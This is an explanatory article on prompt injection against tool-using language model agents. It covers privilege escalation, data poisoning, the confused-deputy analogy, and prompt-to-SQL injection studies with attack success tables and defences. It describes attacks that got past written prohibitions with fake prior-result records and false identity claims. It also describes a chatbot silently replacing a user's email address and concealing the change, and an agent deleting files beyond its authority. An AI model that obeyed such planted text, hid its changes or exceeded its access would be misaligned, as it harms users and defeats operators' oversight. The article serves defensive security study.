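# How instructions to language model agents can escalate privileges and poison stored data

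## How text from an outsider comes to use an agent's permissions

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending an email or editing a file. An agent needs permissions to use these tools, and it often has more permissions than the people who write to it. Someone who cannot open a database may therefore be able to change it through the agent. This can cause two kinds of harm. Privilege escalation is when a person causes an effect that the access rules deny them. Data poisoning is when someone gets false or malicious content into a store that later users, agents or training runs rely on. A store is any data that outlasts one exchange, such as database records, an agent's saved notes or its configuration.

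### The agent and its loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). The harness, the software around the model, provides these abilities. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as what determines which information the model receives, which tools it may call, where the state of the work is stored and when the run stops.

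The model's input includes the system prompt, in which the developer tells the model how to behave and lists the tools available to it. The harness also manages memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates the context window, the text a model can take in at one time, from long-term memory, which the harness keeps in a database. When an agent "remembers" a customer, the harness has saved some text and later put it back into the model's input.

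An agent gets its permissions from its tools. A database tool logs in under some account, and the agent can do whatever that account is allowed to do. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, observe that agents by default run as a single principal, the security term for one party with one set of rights. Such an agent can call any of its tools at any time, regardless of what it has just read.

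*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI works, OpenAI's programming agent, which runs on the user's computer. The harness first assembles an input from a system message, tool definitions, the developer's instructions, a description of the folder and its permissions, and finally the user's request. The model then returns either an answer or a request for a tool call, which is only text naming a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model requests the command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the input and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one user request, until the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call.

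The README creates a security problem because its contents go into the model's input no matter who wrote them, and can influence the model's next tool call. They also stay there, because each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The harness may not check every call the model makes. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but tools that the user connects from other servers have to enforce their own limits.

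### One stream of text, ranked by level

Older kinds of software keep commands apart from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to run it as code. A programmer can send a database a query with slots for user input, and the database will never run the slots' contents as a command. Language models have no such separation, because instructions, questions and retrieved documents all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text). The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many attacks on language model applications to this single channel. It likens the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a web form and the database runs them.

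In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C objects to the comparison. A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers have a boundary to enforce, but a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He doubts that anything will prevent the mixing as completely as the slots prevented SQL injection. The two accounts agree on the mechanism. Kim and colleagues add that it is hard to establish which passage led to a given tool call, because every token in the input can contribute to the output. Measuring that influence typically requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not provide. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to keep directives apart from content "instruction boundary collapse".

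Developers try to control which text a model follows by giving each piece an instruction level and training the model to prefer the higher level when two pieces conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give answers away. If a student asks for just the answer, the model should offer a first step instead.

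Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all responses the model could give, and Cᵢ the set of responses acceptable to level i, counting down from the system message. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level of instructions further narrows the set of acceptable responses, unless it would leave none, in which case it is disregarded. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's request is disregarded.

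The rule only settles conflicts. If a tool output asks for something that no higher level forbids, the intersection is not empty, and the model should comply if the formula is read literally. OpenAI addresses this case in its explanation, where it wants the model to ignore malicious instructions in tool outputs, but the model then has to recognise them as malicious.

Training makes a model more likely to follow the ranking but cannot guarantee that it will. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, on conflicts of this kind. Averaged over 16 tests, the share of cases in which it followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed in about 12% of cases. A text's level also depends on where the harness puts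 it, regardless of who wrote it, and can change as the text moves through the system.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker lacks

The attacker considered here has no credentials for the store and cannot read or alter the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or the harness's code. He has an ordinary interface, a channel open to people without special rights, such as a chat box, form, email address, review page or rating button. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a similar attacker in its experiments, one who can only influence the inputs and cannot tamper with the agent, its system instruction or its tools.

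Many studies of poisoning assume an attacker with more access than a person at the chat box has. NIST sorts attackers by capability, and two of its categories fit the ordinary interface. Query access lets an attacker send requests to the model, and resource control lets them change a document or web page that the model will read. Training data control goes further and lets them insert or alter training samples, for instance by buying web domains that a published dataset points to and replacing the pages. Model control lets them change the model's parameters. An experiment on agent memory may likewise start with an attacker who can already write to the memory file, which is the access that the person at the chat box is trying to obtain. These experiments show what poisoned data does once it is in place, but not whether an outsider could have put it there.

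An attacker in the weaker position can use direct or indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the agent's own user types the adversarial instruction, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Ying and colleagues write the agent's next tool call as T = A(I, Q, C), where I is the system instruction, Q is the user's query and C is the content retrieved from outside. A direct attack adds text to Q, whereas an indirect attack adds text to C and leaves Q harmless. In longer tasks, the function also includes the history of earlier steps, so a document read at one step can affect a tool call several steps later.

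David C illustrates the indirect route with a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey even though the candidate never had access to the system. A direct attacker works against the operator's rules, whereas NIST notes that an indirect attack often harms the user.

An attack can work without containing anything that looks like an instruction to a model. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The search returns a fake guide, and the agent runs the attacker's script because the user asked it to follow the guide. They class this separately, as data injection. A defence that checks for text trying to override the user would miss this attack, because the fake guide doesn't conflict with the user's request.

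### The confused deputy

Security researchers had a name for this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about use of the programming language in a file called STAT, in the same directory. The staff let it write to STAT by giving it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

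The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write his debugging output there. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. It was, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because some users may have a right to write there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. Refusing BILL by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Hardy argues that the code was correct until the compiler received its permit.

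Hardy argues that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources". It was supposed to use its own permit for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to which file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user who wanted his output in BILL would have had to supply a capability for BILL, which he didn't have.

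### A clinic's booking assistant

An invented case shows how the same thing happens with an agent. A clinic runs a booking assistant for patients and staff. The assistant's database account can edit every record because receptionists need it to. Patients may edit only their own records, and this rule is written in the model's system prompt. One patient wants another patient's appointment messages sent to his phone.

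He first logs in to the chat as himself and asks the assistant to replace the phone number on her record, giving a plausible reason. The harness places his request at user level, below the system prompt that forbids it, so the model should refuse. If the model complies anyway, it proposes a call to the update tool with her record and his number. The harness executes the call under the clinic's account, which has the right to edit every record, so the database writes the change.

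For his second attempt, he writes a note in the free-text field of the clinic's registration form, which is meant for anything the staff should know. The note asks for the same change and is worded like an office task. The form sits in the database until the next morning, when a receptionist asks the assistant to summarise the new forms. The harness fetches them and appends their text as tool output, which ranks lowest. If the model treats the note as part of the task, it proposes the same update call, and the database again accepts it. The system prompt protects the record less well here, even though the note ranks lower than the chat message did. The user is now a receptionist, who may edit any record, so a rule about what patients may change does not clearly forbid the call.

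| Role | Hardy's compiler | The booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Deputy's own authority | Permit to write any file in SYSX | Account that can edit every record |
| Outsider's authority | The user's own file rights | The patient's right to edit his own record |
| What the outsider supplies | A file name | A chat message or a note in a form |
| What checks the write | The operating system, against the compiler's permit | The database, against the clinic's account |
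| What the outsider reaches | The billing file | Another patient's record |

The agent's case is harder than that of Hardy's compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and debugging output in separate operations, each with a known purpose, so a programmer could at least try to attach the right authority to each. In the agent, one model derives every tool call from all the text before it, and the patient's note is in the same input as the receptionist's request. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

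### Two ways of counting success

The injection rate is the share of attempts that write the malicious content to the store. If the patient leaves his note on 100 forms and her phone number changes after 40 of them, the injection rate is 40%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches his final goal, as each study defines that goal. If the clinic goes on to send one of her messages to his phone in 25 of those 100 attempts, the attack success rate is 25%.

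Success rates from different tests are not directly comparable because the goal varies. Ying and colleagues tried one simple method, appending the attacker's task to legitimate text, on undefended agents in two settings. It succeeded in 97% of direct attempts, which only had to swap one language task for another, and in 2.78% of indirect attempts, which had to steer an agent through tool calls in simulated environments such as banking and travel. Another of their seven methods reached 45.14% in the same environments, so the 2.78% rate reflects the choice of attack as well as the difficulty of the task.

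## What counts as privilege escalation and what counts as data poisoning

In ordinary software, authentication establishes who a person is, and authorisation determines what they may do. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (2026) defines privilege escalation as a user gaining access beyond that authorisation, for instance because a security check is missing. With an agent, the check may be present and work as designed, as the database's check did at the clinic. The difficulty is deciding whose authorisation to test a change against.

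### What a person may do and what the agent did

Privilege escalation through an agent can be defined by comparing two sets of effects. Let R(u) be the effects that the access rules allow person u to cause, and E(u) the effects that the agent caused because of text that u wrote. Person u has escalated his privileges if E(u) contains anything outside R(u). The patient's R(u) includes edits to his own record, but his E(u) includes an edit to someone else's, so he has escalated his privileges whether he typed the request or left it in a form. The receptionist's wider rights don't change this, because she did not write the text.

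Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a check on a tool call needs both a record of who delegated authority to whom and a separate record of where content came from. The check can then consider the writer as well as the user. At the clinic, the delegation record shows that the receptionist's agent may edit patients' details, and the provenance record shows that a patient wrote the note behind this edit.

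The comparison has to cover the combined effect of tool calls as well as each call on its own. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a sequence of calls that are each authorised but together exceed the intended authorisation. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send email. If text written by a stranger gets the agent to email him the list, a system that checks one call at a time will not detect the escalation.

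Other definitions start from the user's task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any agent action τ ∉ T_q, where T_q is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's query q. This includes opening the front door when the agent's owner only asked for her messages, but also a needless, harmless weather search from which nobody gains anything. If a guest types a request to open the door, opening it is the smallest action that fulfils his query, so the formula, read literally, doesn't count it as an escalation. Yet Ji and colleagues want to cover direct injection by malicious users. They also concede that T_q is often unknown in advance.

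Kim and colleagues define the attacker more narrowly, as an outsider who gains private data or actions that require the user's permission. Their user is always the victim, which leaves out the patient at the chat box. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) divides the outsider's attack into two cases according to the agent's rights. In its confused deputy case, injected content turns the agent's legitimate authority to the attacker's goal. In its privilege escalation case, injected content gets the agent to use or acquire permissions that its task does not require. Both are escalations when measured against the outsider's rights, but they call for different defences. Limiting the agent to the permissions its task requires blocks tools the task does not need, but an attacker can still misuse the tools it does need.

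### Text that gains rank or reach

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction privilege escalation" for an attack in which the attacker gets the harness to place his text at a higher instruction level than it started at. The paper distinguishes this from prompt injection, where the text stays at its original level and the attacker tries to get the model to follow it anyway.

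*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rise in level and adds that the text's scope can also widen. Text from a web page normally disappears when the agent's session ends. But if the agent copies it into a memory file, the text can return in every later session on that project, or in all of the user's work.

The literature uses "privilege escalation" in three senses: reaching a forbidden resource or action, raising the level of text, and widening its scope. These can occur separately. Text that stays at the lowest level can cause a forbidden action, as when the booking assistant obeys a note in a form. Text can also rise in level or widen in scope and have no effect, because no later task makes it relevant. The senses overlap when the writer had no right to change the memory file, since writing to it is then a forbidden action.

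*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that promoted text can be correct and still carry unjustified authority, even when the model follows its instruction ranking. Suppose an agent reads an accurate website tip about building a piece of software and stores it as a standing instruction. The website's author then influences tasks that the user never asked him about.

### Three targets of data poisoning

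Data poisoning is easiest to define by its target, which may be records that people read, memory or documents that agents retrieve, or examples used to train a model.

Sources also differ on what counts as data poisoning. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses the term for attacks in which the adversary controls training data. It classifies the poisoning of a knowledge base, a collection of documents that the harness searches for relevant text, as indirect prompt injection. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies "data poisoning" to inserting adversarial records into an agent's memory and knowledge base. OWASP (2025), a software security organisation, lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk from identity and privilege abuse.

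In direct training-set poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters the samples himself, and the harm appears only after a developer trains a model on them. The three targets compare with direct poisoning as follows.

- **Records that people read.** A false phone number does its damage when a receptionist dials it. No model changes, and correcting the entry ends the problem, apart from any decisions that people have already taken.
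- **Memory and documents that agents retrieve.** The content takes effect the next time the harness puts it into a model's input, again without any training. A single document may be enough. Vassilev and colleagues cite Phantom, an attack framework that pursues several adversarial goals with one poisoned document in a knowledge base. Deleting the document stops further retrieval.
- **Examples that train a model.** An outsider can contribute these through an ordinary interface if the developer trains on chats or ratings. He has less control than someone who edits the dataset, because the developer may discard his contribution. If it gets through, it can alter the model's weights just as a directly planted sample would.

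The last target is the hardest to repair. Deleting a bad example after training leaves its influence in the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that removing it exactly requires retraining from the start or from a saved checkpoint. One defence they describe works better against direct poisoning. A dataset's publisher can issue cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of each file, so anyone who downloads the data can detect a page an attacker has since replaced. A dishonest rating passes this check if it was already in the dataset when the publisher computed the hash.

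Hu and colleagues' attacker publishes a malicious tool that a user must install, rather than working through the ordinary interface. Once the agent calls the tool, the tool's code can write to the agent's memory using the agent's own file access, so the attacker doesn't have to get the model to write anything.

### Jailbreaking, data theft and misinformation

A jailbreak is an attempt to get around the restrictions on what a model may output. Vassilev and colleagues classify the resulting misuse separately from attacks on integrity, availability and privacy. A person who gets a chatbot to write forbidden text has not gained access to anyone else's resources or changed stored data. But if they use the same wording to make an agent call a tool, and the call does something they have no right to do, the jailbreak has become a means of privilege escalation.

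Data theft does not count as poisoning, because it violates the confidentiality of data rather than its integrity. Theft through an agent is also privilege escalation if the thief had no right to read the data. An attacker who steals an access token and uses it himself does not need the agent as a deputy, so *Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft as a separate threat.

Many papers divide these harms more finely. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists data exfiltration, unauthorised action, financial manipulation, privilege escalation and persistent compromise as separate goals. It uses "privilege escalation" only for extending what the agent itself can do, for example by enlarging its set of tools. If escalation were measured against the outsider's rights instead, a fraudulent payment or a deleted file would also count. A success rate for "privilege escalation" in one paper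 may therefore exclude attacks that another paper includes.

Misinformation becomes poisoning only when someone deliberately gets it into a store that others rely on. A web page might use indirect prompt injection to make a chatbot summarise a source wrongly. That misleads one reader, but the false summary isn't stored unless somebody saves it. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications also has separate entries for data and model poisoning and for misinformation, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

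### How one harm leads to the other

Ji and colleagues describe a smart home with an owner and guests. A guest may leave messages but may not open the front door. The agent has tools for both. Suppose a guest leaves a message containing an instruction to open the door. He is allowed to leave messages, so he has not escalated his privileges yet, but he has put malicious content into stored data that the owner relies on. If the owner then asks for her messages and the agent obeys the instruction, the poisoned record has caused a privilege escalation.

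Ji and colleagues tried this against SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to resist injected instructions, and found that the attack remained highly feasible. They combined the owner's request and the attacker's instruction into one input by hand, so the experiment tests whether the model obeys the instruction but does not show whether it would do so after fetching a stored message.

Privilege escalation can also come first and lead to data poisoning. When the clinic's patient gets the assistant to replace a phone number, the escalation produces a false record that staff will then trust.

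### Hard cases

A shop's chatbot can apply any discount, and its instructions do not mention a limit. A customer asks for 90% off and gets it. Surapani and colleagues note that an operator may expose tools that a given user is not authorised to use, so the chatbot's ability to apply the discount does not prove that the customer was entitled to it. The limits in the shop's other sales channels are better evidence. If its website caps discounts at 10%, or a clerk would need a manager's approval, then a rule exists and the customer has escalated his privileges. If the shop has no limit anywhere, he has broken no access rule, and the shop is at fault for giving the agent more power than the job needed. Xu and colleagues treat such excess permissions as a breach of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires.

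A shop's web page contains an instruction to remember the shop as trustworthy, and a visitor's assistant saves this to her memory. The user never expressed this view, but an assistant that later reads the entry among her preferences will take it for hers. The entry is data poisoning even if the shop is trustworthy, because it is a false record of what she thinks. It is also privilege escalation if the shop had no right to write to her memory, and the shop's text has gained scope by persisting after the visit.

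A customer who overlooks a kettle's automatic switch-off might write a review saying that it has none. His review misleads buyers and their agents as much as a competitor's lie would. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that arises without an adversary from the attacks they classify. It makes sense to apply the same limit here and count only the competitor's lie as data poisoning, since the customer made an honest mistake. The two reviews could be identical, so a filter that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. Their provenance might distinguish them, for example if one account had reviewed fifty rival kettles in a day.

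A user tells her assistant never to ask for confirmation before paying, and it later pays one of her bills twice. She had the right to set the preference, and nobody deceived her, so she has neither escalated her privileges nor poisoned the stored data. That would change if a web page got the assistant to save the preference, or if her colleagues' agents read the same memory and she set the preference to mislead them.

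**An unauthorised change that nobody asked for.** A user asks an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a colleague's project, which the user had no right to delete. Her request started the task but did not steer the agent towards those files. E(u) should include only effects that a person's text steered the agent towards. Otherwise, every mistake an agent makes would count as an attack by its user. Here the agent exceeded its authority on its own. Ji and colleagues' formula would count the deletion as an escalation, but they assume that agents escalate only when adversarial input prompts them, so the case falls outside the problem they set out to solve. Restricting the agent's access to files would prevent this deletion as well as a malicious one, but a detector for injected instructions would not catch it, because no instructions were injected.

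### Attack classes by channel and target

The table below classifies attacks by how they enter and what they change. Attack vectors in Ji and colleagues' account include user queries, tool results, retrieved documents and messages between agents. Feedback has its own column because a rating can influence stored data without containing any text. Third-party content includes web pages and documents, and Zhao and colleagues add tool descriptions from outside providers and skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task.

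In these illustrative examples, "E" marks privilege escalation and "P" marks data poisoning, assuming that the attacker acts deliberately and has no right to the effect.

| What changes | Own chat | Third-party content | Another agent | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action | A guest tells the house agent to open the door (E) | The owner's agent reads a guest's message and opens the door (E) | An agent without payment rights gets another to pay a bill (E) | A support agent reads a survey comment and issues a refund (E) |
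| A setting | A user has the agent make him an administrator (E) | A web page gets the agent to switch off a confirmation step (E) | One agent loosens a configuration file that another loads (E) | An automatic process turns planted complaints into a new rule for the agent (E, P) |
| A record | A patient has another patient's phone number changed (E, P) | A note in a form leads to the same change (E, P) | An agent passes on a false figure and another enters it in the accounts (P, and E if the sender could not edit them) | False ratings raise a product's score (P) |
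| Memory | A user of a shared assistant has it remember an invented policy (P) | A shop's page gets itself remembered as trustworthy (E, P) | An agent saves a misleading summary to shared memory (P) | Approval of a bad answer leads the harness to save it for reuse (P) |
| Training data | A user plants false claims in chats that the developer trains on (P) | An attacker alters a page before a developer collects it (P) | A manipulated agent produces examples for training another model (P) | Dishonest ratings reward bad answers during training (P) |

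## Changing databases and business records through a chatbot or a document

Many websites and companies let people search a database in ordinary language. A customer asks about her last order, or a manager asks for sales by region, and a language model writes the database query that finds the answer. Most of these questions only require reading records. But the model can also write a query that changes or deletes them, and the harness may run whatever the model writes.

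Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic study of this risk in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, originally released in 2023. They call the attack prompt-to-SQL injection, after SQL, the language in which programs send commands to most databases. The attacker can describe what he wants in plain English and have the model write the database command, which he would have to write himself in ordinary SQL injection.

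### How a question becomes a query

The study used LangChain, a popular software library for connecting language models to other programs. LangChain fills the gaps in a text template with the visitor's question, the names of the database's tables and columns, and a limit on the number of results. The finished text contains instructions for the model to act as a database expert and complete a short form with fields for the query, its result and the final answer.

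The model writes the query, and LangChain stops the model at the result field because it would otherwise invent a result. LangChain then runs the query, adds the real result to the text and asks the model to complete the answer. Pedro and colleagues tested two versions of this chatbot. The single-query version runs one query per question. The multi-query version can run several, and the model reads each result before writing the next query.

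An attacker's text can reach the model in a visitor's question, before the model writes any query, or in a stored record that a query returns. Text in a stored record can affect only the answer in the single-query version, but it can also affect the next query in the multi-query version.

As at the clinic, the database checks the rights of the chatbot's account, not the visitor's. On the study's test site, that account could read every table and run any kind of command. Ordinary web pages may also use a powerful account, but a programmer has written their queries in advance, and the visitor only supplies values such as a job number. The chatbot writes its queries in response to each visitor's request. Without another check, any visitor can therefore do whatever the account can do.

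Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) note in *Words Become SQL* that assistants often hold broad database credentials. Many applications also reuse similar templates and tools, so the same misconfiguration recurs across products.

### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues built a small job marketplace whose database had one table of registered users and another of job adverts. Their attacker had only a web browser and could type to the chatbot or fill in the site's forms, for example to post an advert. The chatbot used LangChain 0.0.189 and GPT-3.5, both now long out of date. The researchers ran each attack 30 times on each version of the chatbot that could carry it out.

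The researchers tested three cases. In the unrestricted case, LangChain's template contained no rules about what visitors may do. In the direct case, they added written rules to the template, and the attacker tried to overcome them in the chat. In the indirect case, the attacker put text in a job advert, and it took effect when another user asked about the adverts.

| Case | Effect of the attack | Single-query chatbot | Multi-query chatbot |
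|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Deletes a table | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted | Changes another user's record | 100% | 100% |
| Unrestricted | Lists all users' details | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | Writes to the database despite a ban | 100% | 100% |
| Direct | Reads another user's data despite a ban | 100% | 100% |
| Indirect | Gives other users a false answer | 100% | 60% |
| Indirect | Replaces another user's email address and hides the change | Not possible | 100% |

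The unrestricted attacks were plain requests. A visitor asked the chatbot to change another user's phone number, and the model wrote the update. Nothing in the model's input indicated that the visitor wasn't allowed to change it.

The false answer to job seekers was that the site had no jobs. When this attack failed against the multi-query chatbot, the chatbot either left out the planted advert or listed it beside the real ones.

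The email attack did more lasting damage. When a user asked to see the job adverts, the chatbot fetched them along with the planted one. It then replaced the victim's email address with the attacker's, so the attacker could take over the victim's account. It fetched the adverts again and answered the user's question without mentioning the planted advert or the changed address.

Pedro and colleagues chose these seven attacks as representative examples from many they had tried, and they set the model's random variation to zero. The 100% success rates therefore show that a working attack could be repeated reliably, but not how often an attacker's first attempt would work.

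*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the software engineering conference ICSE, gives the same success rates for a newer release of LangChain, with 20 runs per attack. The researchers also reproduced the attacks on LlamaIndex, a competing library. In this version the attacker starts without knowing the table names but can learn them by asking the chatbot, since neither library prevents the model from revealing them.

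### Why written prohibitions failed

The first rule the researchers added told the model never to modify data and to refuse any request to do so. The rule blocked a direct order to ignore it and delete a table. The attack succeeded when it also included a fake record, in LangChain's format, showing that the model had already carried out the command. GPT-3.5 continued the pattern and wrote the forbidden query.

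This worked because LangChain's form and the visitor's question reach the model as one text. LangChain's code has a record of which fields it filled in, but the model can identify them only by their labels, and a visitor can type the same labels.

The second rule was meant to protect other users' data. The harness inserted the logged-in user's ID number into the template, and the rule told the model to return only that user's records. When a visitor asked for someone else's email address, the model wrote a query for records belonging to both users. No record belonged to both, so the database returned nothing. But when the visitor claimed to be the other user, the model accepted the claim and left out the restriction.

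In a conventional program, the user's identity comes from the login, and nothing he types on the page can change it. The chatbot's harness also identified the visitor correctly, but it passed his identity to the model as a sentence, which he could contradict in his own message.

Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that their rules were fairly simple and that longer ones with examples of attacks might work better. They know of no way to write a prompt that is provably secure against every input. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes a similar failure in a demonstration for the security company Trend Micro. His assistant was under written instructions to protect certain tables, but it queried them after repeated false statements about what the visitor could see. Park gives no success rate.

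### Other models and real applications

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the multi-query chatbot. The other five could run both versions, and every attack on the written rules worked against all five, except that the email attack failed against GPT-4.

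The email attack also only partly worked on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Both changed the victim's address, but then either revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the update without answering. Pedro and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with complicated instructions, not to any ability to detect the attack. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required more elaborate attack texts.

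The researchers later hired a red team, testers who take the attacker's role, to examine five real open-source applications. All five were vulnerable. *Words Become SQL* reports that multi-step attacks through stored text succeeded in three of them against GPT-4, which had earlier resisted such an attack.

The limits that worked were in the applications' code. One application ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out multi-step attacks. At least one application rejected every query that would write to the database, which blocked both direct and multi-step writes but did not prevent false answers.

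The researchers also trained a small model on 361 malicious prompts from their manual tests and had it generate new ones. The model found 48% of the red team's attacks. An attacker with little skill could use the same method to search for weaknesses.

There is less evidence of damage outside the laboratory. Pedro and colleagues write that public reports of customer databases deleted in this way remain rare, perhaps because companies disclose little. But public vulnerability registers list flaws of this type in the libraries, including some where a tool that developers believed was read-only allowed writes.

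### Four defences and their cost

Pedro and colleagues added a chatbot to an existing bookshop application and used it to test four defences. They filled the application's database with 212,404 books and about two million reviews, and planted the indirect attacks in product reviews.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted database account | Deleting tables, changing records, the email attack | Negligible |
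| Query rewriting | Listing all users, reading another user's data | 1.87 milliseconds on average |
| Loading the user's data in advance | Listing all users, reading another user's data | 0.7 milliseconds on average |
| Second model that checks results | False answers, the email attack | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question |

The chatbot can log in to the database with a restricted account that only allows reading, while the rest of the website keeps its ordinary account. The database then rejects any command the model writes to delete a table. However, the researchers could set these rights only for whole tables, so a chatbot that needs to read one user's row could still read everyone else's.

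Query rewriting deals with this gap. Before each query runs, a program replaces any sensitive table in it with a smaller one that contains only the current user's rows. A query for every email address then returns only the current user's. The model can still write the wrong query, but the smaller table contains no other users' data to leak.

In the third defence, the harness fetches the user's own data before the conversation and puts it into the model's input, so the model doesn't need to query the database. This is practical only for small amounts of data, because longer inputs cost more and models have a maximum input length.

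The last defence has a second model read the query's results and stop the process if they appear to contain an attack. This check added between 8% and 20% to the time taken to answer a question. It is also the weakest of the four defences, because an attacker can write the planted text to try to deceive the second model as well. Pedro and colleagues call it a partial mitigation.

Together the four defences stopped all seven attacks. But the researchers had designed them with these attacks in mind, and did not test them against an attacker who knew about the second model and adapted to it. The restricted account and the rewriting do not depend on a model's judgement, so they are more likely to keep working against attacks with new wording. A clinic's booking assistant has to edit records, so it could not use a read-only account. Its harness would need to check whose record each update affects.

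False answers are harder to stop. The job seeker was allowed to read the adverts and the chatbot ran the correct query, so only the second model caught the false answers. Later proposals, including *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) and *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), try to keep untrusted stored text from reaching the model.

### Old web flaws behind a chatbot

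A chatbot can pass an attacker's text to many components besides a database. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe eight well-known web vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, that an attacker can exploit through a language model. In most cases, the model carries the attacker's text to a component that was already insecure and that treats the model's output as safe.

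One documented example is a shop's chatbot that looked up orders by number. The lookup function did not check whether the person asking owned the order, and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern. An outsider could collect other customers' email addresses and delivery details by asking for one order after another. A conventional web page with the same missing check would have leaked the same data.

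Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found documented cases for five of the eight vulnerabilities and constructed the other three by analogy. They tested only server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request that the attacker could not send directly.

The test application, TicketOracle, stores concert details, ticket prices and reviews, and an assistant answers visitors' questions about them. The assistant's only tool fetches a web address and returns the contents. The server that runs the assistant also runs an administration service that can delete users. This service accepts requests only from the server itself, so an outsider cannot connect to it, but the assistant can. The attacker guesses the service's internal address from common naming conventions and asks the assistant to fetch it. The service checks where the request came from but not who asked for it, which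 makes the assistant a confused deputy.

The researchers ran ten trials of each attack on seven models in April 2026. The attack that deleted a user succeeded in all ten trials on five of them: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every attack. The five vulnerable models differed on other attacks. Gemini always refused to test which of the server's ports were open. GPT-oss never disclosed the user records, so a developer who had tested only for leaks might have concluded that it was safe.

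A second version of TicketOracle had a system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. The researchers then planted a concert review containing the claim that the list had been extended. Six models ignored the claim, but Llama acted on it in all ten trials.

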